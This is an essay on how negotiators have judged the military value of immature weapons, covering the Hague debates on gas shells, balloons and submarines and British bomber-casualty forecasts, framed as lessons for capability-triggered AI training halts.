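# Judging a Weapon's Military Value Before It Matures: The Record of Arms Negotiations and the Case of AI

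## What has to be estimated before a weapon matures

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, own or use. Most agreements concern weapons that armies already have and know well, but a few concern weapons that hardly anyone has tried. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 voted on poison gas shells before anyone had developed one, and a 1995 conference in Vienna prohibited lasers built to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle. An early ban is a prohibition that states agree on before armies have used the weapon widely in war. Lawyers call this "ex ante regulation". German peace research institutes developed a related idea, preventive arms control, in the late 1990s. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* (2017) describes its aim as prohibiting dangerous systems before anyone invents or deploys them.

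Negotiators who try to limit a weapon before it matures may give up one that would have won the next war, or spend years on one that would never have been fielded. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness (the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians, and the instability it brings), and that military value usually counts for more. With a new weapon, states have to guess at both. Nobody fully grasped the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states unsure of a weapon's benefit may keep the option open.

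Negotiators would face the same problem under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence. In a capability-triggered halt, states would agree to stop training AI systems once any system shows a specified dangerous capability. They would have to sign before anyone knew how much military value that capability would have and for whom.

### Six estimates in one

Military value is what a weapon adds to a state's ability to win or deter a war after the enemy has adapted to it. A weapon that succeeds for six weeks and then stops working may therefore have very little value. A weapon is mature when it works reliably, factories make it in quantity and forces have settled on a way of using it. Before that point, anyone who puts a figure on its value combines at least six estimates: whether the device will work, what it will do to an unprepared enemy, how fast countermeasures will come, what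 it will cost, whether forces will learn to use it, and which side will gain more.

Defence researchers already divide the idea in a similar way. *Military utility* (Andersson, Bang and colleagues, 2015) breaks the usefulness of a technical system into its effectiveness, its suitability to the force that will operate it and its affordability, always for a particular actor in a particular context. A negotiator also has to spell out how the enemy will respond over time and what the rival would gain from the same weapon. Methods for making such assessments in advance are still new. *Crowd Assessment of the Military Utility of Future Technologies* (Dansarie, Andersson and Silfverskiöld, 2025) presents a web application that collects anonymous expert judgments, and recommends trials with large and varied groups before anyone relies on its validity.

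Forecasters have been most accurate about whether a device will work. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

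That score is respectable, but it measures a narrow achievement. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if anyone had built the system and qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or operated it even experimentally. They deliberately did not require proof in combat, because the impact of a military technology often cannot be observed without a sizeable war. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. A forecaster could be right about that without knowing whether the swarms would decide a campaign. The study also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and it did not count weapons that nobody had predicted.

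A device that works can still fail at its job, so its effect on an unprepared enemy has to be estimated separately. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance for testers from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), defines a system as operationally effective if representative operators can accomplish the mission with it in the intended environment. Meeting the written specifications is only part of the evidence. Testers try to include representative threats, but they cannot include an opponent who has spent six months studying the weapon in order to defeat it.

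The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers itself by satellite signals, shows how much a weapon's performance can depend on that opponent. The US Army tested a new version in Arizona in early 2014. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* records a reliability of 97 percent, against a requirement of 90, and a median miss of 2 metres, with the required accuracy achieved whether or not the testers jammed the satellite signal. Ukraine later fired Excalibur shells at a Russian army that had invested in jamming for years. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, and within months fewer than one in ten did. The later figures are uncertain, since crews fired far fewer shells by then and observers missed many of the impacts, but the drop is too large for a moderate error to explain. It is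 also unclear which version of the shell Ukraine was firing, so the episode does not refute the Arizona tests.

Russian jamming also weakened some weapons faster than others. Guided bombs known as JDAMs surprised the Russians in February 2023 but lost much of their accuracy within weeks. An improved guidance system helped, but the Russians stepped up their countermeasures over the summer. The small, air-dropped GBU-39 bomb continued to hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew that Russia would jam Western weapons would still not have known which ones would stay accurate.

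Cost is harder to estimate than it looks, because the figure that matters is the cost of each successful result. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* puts the cost of one successful Excalibur hit at $300,000 in January 2023 and $1.9 million that August. An estimate that misjudges countermeasures will therefore misjudge cost too.

A weapon's value also depends on whether people learn to use it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to absorb the changes it brings. Small practical difficulties matter too. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped firing Excalibur before American deliveries ended, in part because each shell required time-consuming calculations and programming. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of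 acquisition, said of soldiers sent an adapted weapon that did not work, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside."

The remaining estimate is of relative advantage, meaning how much more one state gains from a weapon than its rival does. Even an excellent weapon can leave a country that owns it worse off if its enemies will own it too and have more use for it. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and again in 1139, and Scharre and Lamberth think the most likely reason is that it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. If so, the popes accepted that the crossbow worked and objected to who would benefit from it. Rulers added crossbowmen to their armies anyway. The humourist Finley Peter Dunne satirised the same reasoning in a sketch of the 1907 Hague conference, which Lawrence Freedman retells in *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?* (2025). A delegate from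 the cannibal islands proposes eating prisoners of war, and the German delegate objects that this would give the islands an unfair advantage.

### A correct forecast of the device, a wrong forecast of its value

Suppose engineers promise a $100,000 rocket that homes on the heat of a tank's engine and hits four times out of five. The army's existing unguided rockets cost $20,000 each and hit one time in twenty. The staff calculates that $100 million worth of the new rockets would hit 800 tanks, while the same amount spent on the old ones would hit 250.

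When war comes, the rocket hits tanks that have nothing to hide their heat 80% of the time, exactly as the engineers predicted. But after the first 200 shots, the enemy begins to tow cheap heaters behind its tanks, and from then on the rocket hits 16% of the time.

| | Old rocket | Homing rocket, forecast | Homing rocket, in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one | $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
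| Number bought for $100 million | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 80% | 80% for 200 shots, then 16% for 800 |
| Tanks hit | 250 | 800 | 288 |

The staff expected the homing rockets to hit 550 more tanks than the old rockets, but the gain was only 38. Every statement about the device was true, yet the estimate of its value was more than fourteen times too high. If crews mishandle one homing rocket in four and waste the shot, the total falls to 216 tanks, fewer than the old rockets would have hit.

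If the rival has the same rocket, in the same numbers and with the same results, each side hits 38 more tanks than before. The first state has 500 tanks and the rival has 5,000, so the additional hits amount to 7.6 percent of the first state's fleet and less than 1 percent of the rival's. The rocket is worth having when considered on its own, but a ban would be better for the first state, provided that the rival kept to it.

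### Expected value, realised value and misjudgment

In the example, the rocket's expected value, meaning the military value that decision-makers attributed to it at the time of the talks, was 550 tanks. Its realised value, the value it later showed, was 38. A weapon can show its value in use, in tests or in its effect on rivals' plans, which counts even if the weapon is never used. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of chemical weapons makes enemy troops fight in protective gear, which slows them down, limits their vision and makes their aim worse.

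If states keep an early ban and stop work on the weapon, nobody finds out what it would have done. Historians have to estimate its value from trials, rivals' programmes or similar weapons that did reach the battlefield. When a ban fails, there is usually plenty of evidence. Mistakes in judging a weapon's value are therefore easier to find where bans failed, whether or not they were more common there.

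A weapon's realised value can differ from its expected value without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the staff had estimated in its papers that there was a one-in-three chance of cheap decoys, and had expected 38 extra tanks with decoys and 550 without. The average, weighted by those odds, is about 379 extra tanks, so keeping the rocket was a sensible decision, and the decoys that appeared were bad luck the staff had allowed for. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the one-in-three estimate was right. The staff would have misjudged the rocket if it had declared decoys impossible, or had never mentioned them in its papers while the enemy was openly buying heaters. To establish a misjudgment, a historian must show a clear gap between expected and realised value from records of the time, taking into account any odds and doubts the decision-makers attached to their forecast.

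To apply this to a real negotiation, one needs to know what the participants said at the time, what happened later, and whether the gap between the two affected the outcome of the ban. Internal papers are better evidence of what participants believed than speeches are, since a delegate whose government is building a weapon has good reason to play it down in public. The last question is easy to forget. In the example, the smaller state's staff misjudged the rocket badly, but the error did not change its vote, because the state would have wanted a ban whether it relied on the forecast figures (550 extra hits would have wiped out its whole fleet) or the true ones.

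### The main early bans and attempts

The dates below are those of the agreement or the conference. The treaty on environmental modification forbids the hostile use of techniques that alter weather or other natural processes. Scharre and Lamberth date it to 1976, when the UN General Assembly approved the text, though states signed it in 1977. The bombers of 1932 only loosely fit the definition of an early ban, since air forces had already bombed cities in the First World War, but governments were still guessing what a large modern bomber fleet would do.

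| Date | Weapon | Stage of development at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1868, St Petersburg | Explosive bullets under 400 grams | Working rounds, not yet in wide use |
| 1899, The Hague | Shells that spread poison gas | Not yet developed |
| 1899, The Hague | Projectiles dropped from balloons | Crude and inaccurate |
| 1899, The Hague (proposal, not adopted) | Submarines | Early boats in a few navies |
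| 1907, The Hague (renewal, few major powers joined) | Projectiles dropped from balloons and aircraft | Airships and aeroplanes in early trials |
| 1932–34, Geneva (proposal, not adopted) | Bomber aircraft | In service and improving fast |
| 1972, Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Produced and tested, hardly used in battle |
| 1977, Environmental Modification Convention | Weather and other natural processes as weapons | Cloud seeding tried in war, the rest mostly speculative |
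| 1995, Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Prototypes, with two models advertised for sale |

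## Gas shells, balloons and submarines at The Hague, 1899 and 1907

Hull, a historian who covered the second Hague conference as a journalist, traces the first to the summer of 1898 in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (1908). Three senior Russian officials were trying to avoid replacing outdated artillery with a new and expensive kind. Their discussion widened to armaments in general, and Tsar Nicholas II invited other governments to a conference. Mallison, in *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, thinks Russia's technical lag behind other states probably played a part too. A state that has fallen behind has reason to want a freeze on new weapons, even if it doesn't know what they will be worth.

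Russia's programme for the conference, reprinted in Scott (1915), *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*, proposed bans on all new firearms and explosives, on projectiles dropped from balloons, and on submarines, but did not mention gas. Delegates soon disagreed over what counted as a "new" firearm. Captain Scheine, the Russian naval delegate, explained that he meant an entirely new type of weapon, not an improvement on an old one. Admiral Pephau of France answered that a new type was only an old type that had been gradually improved.

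The delegates then voted on automatic rifles, which inventors had demonstrated but no army had adopted. Nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Holls (1900), a member of the American delegation, points out in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that Russia was the only great power to favour the ban. The other great powers would not accept a limit on improvements that made their forces more efficient.

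Bans on particular weapons had a better chance of being adopted. Each proposal went from a subcommission of military or naval specialists to a full commission, and then to the conference. Many delegates voted yes on condition that everyone else did the same, so a ban could win a majority without anyone having agreed to it.

### Gas shells

After losing on firearms, Scheine dropped the ban on new explosives and proposed one on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary objected that every explosive gives off more or less harmful gas. Scheine replied that he meant only shells whose purpose was to spread gas, not those that produced it incidentally. The official text, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, accordingly covers projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and the word "sole" excludes ordinary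 high-explosive shells.

Supporters of the ban compared gas to poisoning an enemy's drinking water. They could cite no examples of gas shells causing such harm, but they expected them to kill more civilians in a besieged city than ordinary shells would, and they thought suffocation was a crueller death than being shot.

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and a celebrated theorist of sea power, cast the only vote against the ban in the subcommission. Hull prints the three reasons that he asked to have recorded:

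- Nobody had a working gas shell or had tested one adequately. A delegate who voted now could not know whether it would be decisive, or whether it would injure men more than was needed to put them out of action.
- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used both without scruple. Gas might turn out to be more merciful than the weapons already allowed, or less.
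- It made no sense to be tender about suffocating men with gas while accepting that a torpedo could sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred of them.

Only the first of these reasons depends wholly on ignorance. The comparison with drowning would be no stronger or weaker if armies had been firing gas shells for twenty years. Mahan was also under orders from John Hay, the American secretary of state, who had instructed his delegates not to lend their influence to such proposals. Hay told them that the more destructive wars became, the longer peace had tended to last, and that he doubted the wisdom of restraining American inventors. Mahan may well have believed his first reason, but he would probably have voted the same way without it.

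Ambassador Andrew White, the head of Mahan's delegation, was not persuaded. He wrote in his diary that gas bombs might kill vast numbers of people in towns, including women and children, whereas torpedoes were used only against an enemy's military and naval forces. He still went along with Mahan, asking "what can a layman do" against the foremost experts of the day. His diary entry made forecasts about both weapons, and the one about torpedoes turned out to be badly wrong.

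When the proposed ban on gas shells reached the full commission, six of the states in favour had made their support conditional on a unanimous vote, so the commission's president asked the Americans to join them. Mahan refused, calling it a question of principle. In the final vote, every state voted in favour except the United States and Britain, which voted against.

Britain at first supported the gas ban. Its naval delegate, Vice-Admiral Sir John Fisher, voted for it in the subcommission, and Anderson, in *“Jacky” Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*, reports that Fisher thought it unlikely that anyone would ever develop such a weapon. Britain then changed its vote to win American support against a ban on expanding bullets, which British troops were using. Its official reason was that the vote had not been unanimous. Nothing suggests that Fisher had changed his mind about gas. He attached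 so little value to it that he could readily vote for the ban and then trade that vote for American support. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, which left the United States as the only power at the conference outside it.

### Gas in the war

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, puts the number of victims at more than 5,000.

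The declaration covered only projectiles, so a defender of the attack could say that Germany had broken no promise by releasing gas from cylinders in a trench. A critic could reply that the delegates had wanted to stop armies from suffocating each other, and had written about shells because they had imagined no other means. The choice between these readings depends on whether one thinks a treaty binds by its words or by its purpose. Drafters can fit their wording to a weapon that already exists, but in 1899 they had to guess how the gas would be delivered as well as what it would do.

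The word "sole" left another gap, because a shell that threw out steel fragments as well as gas had two purposes and so was lawful on a strict reading.

The declaration did not fail because of its wording, since armies went on to fire exactly the kind of gas-filled shells the delegates had in mind. By 1918, high commands had left the decision to fire them to officers in the field, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on the history of chemical disarmament. The declaration also bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed once a state outside it joined either side. Read literally, it ceased to bind anyone in April 1917, when the United States, which had not joined it, entered the war. Mahan could hardly have planned this effect when he voted against the declaration.

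The military results are harder to assess than the legal ones. Official British figures list 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062 died, or a little over 3 percent. An American magazine writer claimed in 1935 that 24 percent of US soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel had died, against 2 percent of those wounded by gas. Advocates of chemical warfare used such figures to present gas as a humane weapon, and on the face of it the figures support Mahan on the question of mercy.

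The casualty figures do not settle the question. The Trench notes that whole categories of victims never entered the official statistics and that nobody had yet measured the long-term effects. The death rate also reflects the protection that soldiers had. A gas that kills 3 in 100 casualties among trained men with masks may kill many more among men without training or masks, and the averages combine both groups.

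By 1918 masks and strict drill protected soldiers from the worst effects of gas. It was always present at the front, and troops came to regard it as one nuisance among many, like the rain and the rats. Critics after the war said that gas had not decided a single battle. Its advocates replied that the early clouds had depended on the wind, the artillery had been inaccurate, and more powerful agents such as lewisite, a blistering arsenic compound, had arrived too late. They also pointed to colonial campaigns in which gas had worked well.

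That last piece of evidence is weaker than they thought, because the people attacked in those campaigns had hardly any protective equipment and could not retaliate, whereas the enemy on the Western Front had adapted. The excuses about wind and artillery may be true, but they concern a better gas weapon that nobody had used.

Gas still had some value, mostly defensive. A commander whose opponent used gas needed it too, because otherwise only his own troops would be worn down physically and mentally. Once both sides had it, neither gained much of an advantage.

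Fisher was wrong to think that gas shells would probably never exist. Sixteen years later they were becoming routine. Mahan made no forecast and asked to wait for one. White feared gas would be used on towns, but armies in the First World War used it mainly against each other's lines. Better foresight probably would not have changed the vote. A British admiral who expected gas to work might have opposed the ban from the start, but almost every other state would still have had to decide whether it wanted to face the weapon and whether it trusted its rivals not to use it.

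### Balloons

The delegates in 1899 could judge the balloon from existing models, which drifted with the wind and could carry very little. General Den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands worried about future weapons, because chemistry was advancing so fast that he could foresee balloons dropping projectiles full of poisonous or sleep-inducing gas among troops, who would have no defence. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia said that the existing means of injuring the enemy were sufficient. General Mounier of France added that bombs from balloons might hit civilians. The subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

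Captain William Crozier of the US Army was among those who voted yes. A week later he asked his colleagues to reconsider and limit the ban to five years. Hull gives his speech at length, and it is much more careful than most of what was said at the conference.

Crozier began by saying that nobody had any experience of the weapon they proposed to forbid forever. He was content to ban the balloon of 1899, which could not be steered. It dropped small loads on whatever it happened to be passing over, and the explosives would fall on soldiers and civilians alike without deciding anything. But if inventors made a balloon that could be steered and aimed, he argued, it might appear over the critical point of a battle at the critical moment, settle the outcome there, and spare everyone who was somewhere else. It might also shorten wars. He urged the delegates to "confine our action within the limits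 of our knowledge" by adopting a temporary ban, which states could renew if the improved balloon turned out to have the old faults.

One weakness in Crozier's argument is its assumption that an army able to aim a weapon at the decisive point would aim it there. An army with bombs accurate enough to spare civilians may still choose to bomb a city. Crozier also assumed that governments would be as willing to renew the ban after balloons had improved as they were to adopt it before.

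The British and French delegates supported him. Gilinsky sought a ten-year limit, but the commission accepted five years without a dissenting vote. Hull's account of the debate contains no technical forecast that would favour five years over ten. Holls explains the limit as preserving "liberty of action" if inventors changed the circumstances.

By 1907, three years after the ban ran out, airships had overcome the most glaring fault on Crozier's list, that a balloon could not be steered. During the second conference that summer, news reached The Hague that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour and that a French one, La Patrie, had manoeuvred at a military review. The French prime minister and minister of war spent two hours in La Patrie over Paris and decided to attach a corps of airships to the forts on the German frontier.

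In 1907 Belgium proposed renewing the ban on dropping projectiles from balloons for another five years. Lord Reay, for Britain, supported the Belgians, saying that the earth and the sea were quite enough for war. In August the British moved to extend the ban until the end of a third peace conference, which had no set date, although in 1899 their delegates had spoken for the short term. The conference accepted the British motion by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Lord Reay gave humanitarian grounds. Britain also had an obvious interest in keeping war out of the air, since it was an island that relied on its fleet to keep enemies away, but that is an inference and not something he said.

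The opponents included France and Germany, the two states whose airships had just made the news. Louis Renault, the French jurist, repeated Crozier's case against a permanent ban, and his delegation opposed any rule for the air beyond those that already applied on land. The Germans had voted for renewal in the subcommission on condition that every other state did too, and Hull thinks French opposition probably led them to vote no. The weapon had improved, and the countries that were good at making it did not want to give it up.

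But that explanation covers only part of the list. ICRC lists France and Germany as the only two refusals, whereas Hull lists eight: Germany, Argentina, Spain, France, Montenegro, Persia, Romania and Russia. Montenegro had no lead in airships, and Russia had originally proposed the ban. The United States, where the Wright brothers had flown the first aeroplane less than four years earlier, voted in favour. A state's position in the technical race seems to have mattered a good deal for France, perhaps for Germany, and not much for anyone else.

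Japan abstained because the great military powers did not agree. A promise would have bound Japan towards some of them while it still had to study air warfare because of the others, and it saw little use in that. This argument does not require a view on how valuable airships will be. If there is even a modest chance that they will be very valuable, a state that cannot bind its strongest rivals has no reason to bind itself.

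Forecasts of the airship's value were in any case running far ahead of the airship. A German lieutenant colonel expected soldiers to panic at the thought of a "death-dealing rain" that might come even at night, and considered this effect on morale the main objection to the weapon. An eminent Austrian statesman predicted that air warships would make all the other armaments in the world obsolete. Others warned that frontiers and customs houses would become useless, so that governments would lose the duties on imports just when they needed money for shells to shoot the airships down. (An airship itself cost only about $50,000.)

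The First World War prevented the third conference from meeting, so the renewed ban had no expiry date. This made no practical difference, because France, Germany and Russia had not joined the ban. The 1907 conference also amended the rules of land warfare to prohibit bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to cover attack from the air.

In 1911 the Michelin brothers, the tyre makers, offered prizes to pilots who could drop projectiles accurately. They wanted to convince the French government that aircraft would soon be a formidable weapon and were worth investing in. That November an Italian pilot dropped bombs in the war against Turkey, the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. Italy and Turkey had both voted in 1907 to renew the Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons.

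Crozier was right that a steerable flying machine would arrive soon and that armies would want it, but less clearly right that it would be humane. All the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities before the First World War ended, and even in the Second, bomber crews could not reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. The grander predictions of 1907 came back in more elaborate form when governments tried to ban bombers in the 1930s.

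### Submarines

Submarines were more developed than gas shells but less familiar than balloons. A few navies had early submarines, but nobody had fought with them. Russia asked for a complete ban on their use.

The naval subcommission discussed a ban on submarines on 31 May 1899. Its president called them terrible engines and said that if one nation adopted them, all the others must be free to do so. Britain, Germany, Russia, Japan, Italy and Denmark said that they would accept a ban, or expected to, provided that the others did. France called the submarine an eminently defensive weapon, and the Dutch delegate called it the weapon of the weak. The Austro-Hungarian delegate, whose navy had no submarines, thought that they could be very useful for protecting ports. Siam was concerned about the defence of small nations. Mahan wanted his government to remain entirely free to decide.

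Three weeks later ten states voted for the ban and nine against. The majority meant little, because by Mallison's breakdown all ten votes in favour came with reservations. Five states, including Britain and Germany, made their votes conditional on unanimity, and the other five attached reservations whose terms are not in the record. Denmark had switched to the opposing side. Russia, which had proposed the ban, abstained, as did Serbia and Switzerland. (Hull places this vote in the commission, Mallison in a plenary meeting.) The conference adopted no resolution on submarines.

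Votes for the ban on gas shells had also been conditional on unanimity, but most states went ahead without it. States could overlook a missing signature when they expected little from the weapon, and only two had refused the gas ban. No small country had claimed that it needed gas shells to defend its harbours. Nine states refused the ban on submarines, several because they thought they would be safer with submarines than without them.

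Britain based its policy on a private calculation of relative advantage. Eight days before the conference opened, Captain Reginald Custance, the director of naval intelligence, wrote a memorandum that rejected nearly everything on the Russian list. He made an exception for submarines, according to Anderson, who worked from the Admiralty's files. Custance called the submarine "the arm of the weaker navy" and wanted it banned, along with mines and torpedoes, because British fleets could then blockade enemy ports much more effectively.

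The Dutch delegate and the British intelligence officer thus agreed that the submarine would lie off a coast and threaten the big warships of a stronger fleet. They differed only over whether that was good. Their forecast was quite reasonable for one use of the submarine. Submarines had some value as a threat even when none were present. In April 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia lost one battleship and nearly lost another to mines off Port Arthur, and the rest of the squadron began firing wildly into the water, apparently believing that submarines were attacking.

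By 1907 most of the large navies had submarines, and no one suggested abolishing them in the American or Russian correspondence about the second conference. Britain had bought its first in 1901. That year Admiral Arthur Wilson reportedly called submarine warfare "un-English" and said that captured crews should hang like pirates. By 1914 Britain owned more submarines than Germany did.

The statements from the 1899 debate that Hull and Mallison report do not mention merchant shipping. White's diary suggests why. He argued that gas was worse than the torpedo because torpedoes threatened only armed forces. Custom also required a warship that sank a merchant vessel to see to the safety of the people on board, and a submarine had no room for them. Anyone who expected navies to respect that custom would conclude that a submarine was a poor weapon against trade. Fisher eventually stopped expecting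 this, and shortly before the First World War he warned that German submarines would sink merchant ships and could not save the crews. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, did not believe that a civilised power would do this.

Germany used submarines against shipping in the First World War, and Mallison writes that this brought Britain to the brink of defeat. In April 1917, the worst month, Allied and neutral countries lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping, over half of it British. Lord Lee, First Lord of the Admiralty in 1921, put the total for the war at over 12 million tons and the number of civilians killed at 20,000. He said that Germany had used 375 submarines and lost 203 of them. If the submarines sank all of that tonnage, they averaged about 32,000 tons each.

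Lee gave these figures at a naval conference in Washington, where he was asking other governments to abolish the submarine. He chose them to show that it was useless for honest defence and effective only for murder. He said that millions of British and American soldiers had crossed the sea and that none had been lost except men on hospital ships, so small countries had no reason to want submarines. But he also admitted that Britain had kept an average of 3,000 surface vessels at work against German submarines when no more than nine or ten were operating in the Atlantic approaches to Britain and France, a ratio of at least 300 to one. The French delegation, which wanted a large submarine fleet, could have used the same figures to argue for keeping submarines.

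Custance had been right that a ban on submarines would suit Britain, but he underestimated how much. He was thinking of blockades that Britain would impose on others, and did not foresee that submarines would come close to blockading Britain. Germany, which was building a large surface fleet in 1899, had been ready to give up the weapon that later served it best. France had refused a ban when its most likely opponent at sea was Britain, with which it had almost gone to war over Fashoda in Africa the year before. By 1917 the two countries were allies, and the weapon France had helped to keep lawful was sinking ships that supplied them both. Even if the French delegate had forecast the submarine's development perfectly, he would still have had to predict France's alliances to know whether a ban was in its interest.

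If everyone in 1899 had known what a submarine could do to trade, Britain would have wanted the ban much more. But Germany would have had a strong reason to withdraw its conditional offer, and the small navies would have had no new reason to give up a cheap form of protection. The misjudgment was among the largest on record, but without it the ban would probably still have failed, and by a wider margin.

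### Opposite conclusions from the same ignorance

The votes of the eight great powers at The Hague do not fit a division between governments that trusted new weapons and governments that feared them.

| State | Gas shells, final vote, 1899 | Submarines, 1899 | Balloons, renewal, 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No (accepted in 1907) | Yes, if unanimous | Yes |
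| France | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, if unanimous | No |
| Russia | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, if unanimous | Abstained |
| Austria-Hungary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes, if unanimous | Yes |

Only Italy supported all three bans, though an Italian pilot later dropped the first bombs from an airplane. No power opposed all three. Most powers seem to have judged each weapon separately, by asking who would benefit from a ban.

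Mahan and Crozier stand out because they argued about how to decide on a ban when nobody could yet judge the weapon's military value. They belonged to the same delegation and had the same instructions. Each told his colleagues that they did not know enough about the weapon under discussion to forbid it forever. Mahan concluded that there should be no ban, while Crozier favored a five-year ban.

Some of the difference comes from the weapons. Crozier could examine a balloon and see that it was nearly useless, so an army would lose nothing under a short ban. Mahan had no gas shell to examine because none existed yet, so the US Navy would also have lost nothing under a five-year ban on gas shells. Mahan could have proposed such a ban on his first reason alone, but neither Hull nor Holls mentions that he or anyone else did.

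Mahan and Crozier differed over which side should have to produce the evidence. Mahan wanted gas to remain lawful until somebody had made a shell and shown what it did. He said men would "be able to vote intelligently on the subject" only then. Crozier wanted bombing to remain unlawful until somebody had shown that it could be done well. Both relied on a later vote, with better information, to correct any mistake.

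The later vote on balloons that Crozier had wanted came in 1907. Delegates had better information by then, and because of it France no longer wanted the ban. Gas shells were not reconsidered until after the First World War, in which armies had learned about gas by using it. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American specialists on the chemical warfare subcommittee firmly favoured unrestricted use against troops. The General Board of the US Navy, Mahan's own service, recommended a complete ban, arguing that gas "threatens to become so efficient as to endanger the very existence of civilization". The American delegation sided with the Navy and proposed the ban that Mahan had refused.

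## Overestimates, and mistakes about which side would gain

Fisher underestimated the gas shell and Custance the submarine, but governments have also overestimated weapons. Decision-makers overestimate an immature weapon when they credit it with clearly more value than it later shows. A government makes an error about relative advantage when it judges correctly what a weapon can do but is wrong about which side will gain more from it, as France was when it helped keep the submarine lawful. Better trials might correct an overestimate, but they reveal little about which side will gain more.

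### Fifty casualties per ton

The best-documented overestimate is of the casualties that bombers would cause. Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) traces it, in the chapter *The Expected Attack*, to a small number of raids. German aeroplanes attacked London 18 times in 1917–18, and about 128 of them reached the city. Over the whole war Germany dropped some 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, or 16 casualties per ton. In crowded London the ratio was 52 per ton for the 16 night raids and 121 for the two day raids. The Air Staff decided it was fair to assume 50 casualties per ton in crowded areas, a third of them fatal, or about 17 deaths per ton.

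Planners forecast casualties by multiplying this figure by the weight of bombs an enemy might drop. The worst German raid on London had dropped three tons. The last column below applies the Air Staff's ratio to the later forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Bombs expected per day | Casualties per day at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, then fewer | 5,000 on the first day |
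| 1934 | Up to 150 tons | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons, possibly 3,500 on the first day | 32,200, possibly 175,000 on the first day |
| March 1939 | 700 tons for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. By then most senior officials in the civil departments were using the multiplier of fifty without knowing where it had come from, according to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

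Reports from the Spanish Civil War raised the estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. In March 1938, 42 tons reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and the Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a figure of 72 casualties per ton, including 24 deaths. At 24 deaths per ton, the 700 tons a day forecast in 1939 would have killed about 235,000 people in the first fortnight. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) also allows for the possible 3,500 tons on the first day, and estimates that just over 1.1 million people would have been killed or seriously wounded in September 1939 alone.

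Germany did not begin its mass attacks on London until September 1940. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) puts British civilian deaths for the whole of the Second World War at 60,595, about a tenth of what the committee had expected in sixty days. Deaths were this low even though Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice the 36,000 or so that the 1937 forecast implies (1.8 million casualties at fifty per ton). Those bombs, however, fell over years and often outside the cities.

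The larger mistake was in the assumed number of casualties per ton of bombs. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the actual rate in London and other large cities in 1940–41 at between fifteen and twenty casualties per ton, with four or five deaths. The planners had taken their ratio from a few raids on people who had little organised shelter and applied it unchanged to attacks hundreds of times heavier. Hardly anyone had studied what high explosive does to a city, because the government would not pay for the research.

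Officials deserve credit for some of the gap between forecast and outcome. They believed their own numbers, so they organised shelters and the evacuation of children, and both saved lives. A ratio from 1917–18 could not account for these measures.

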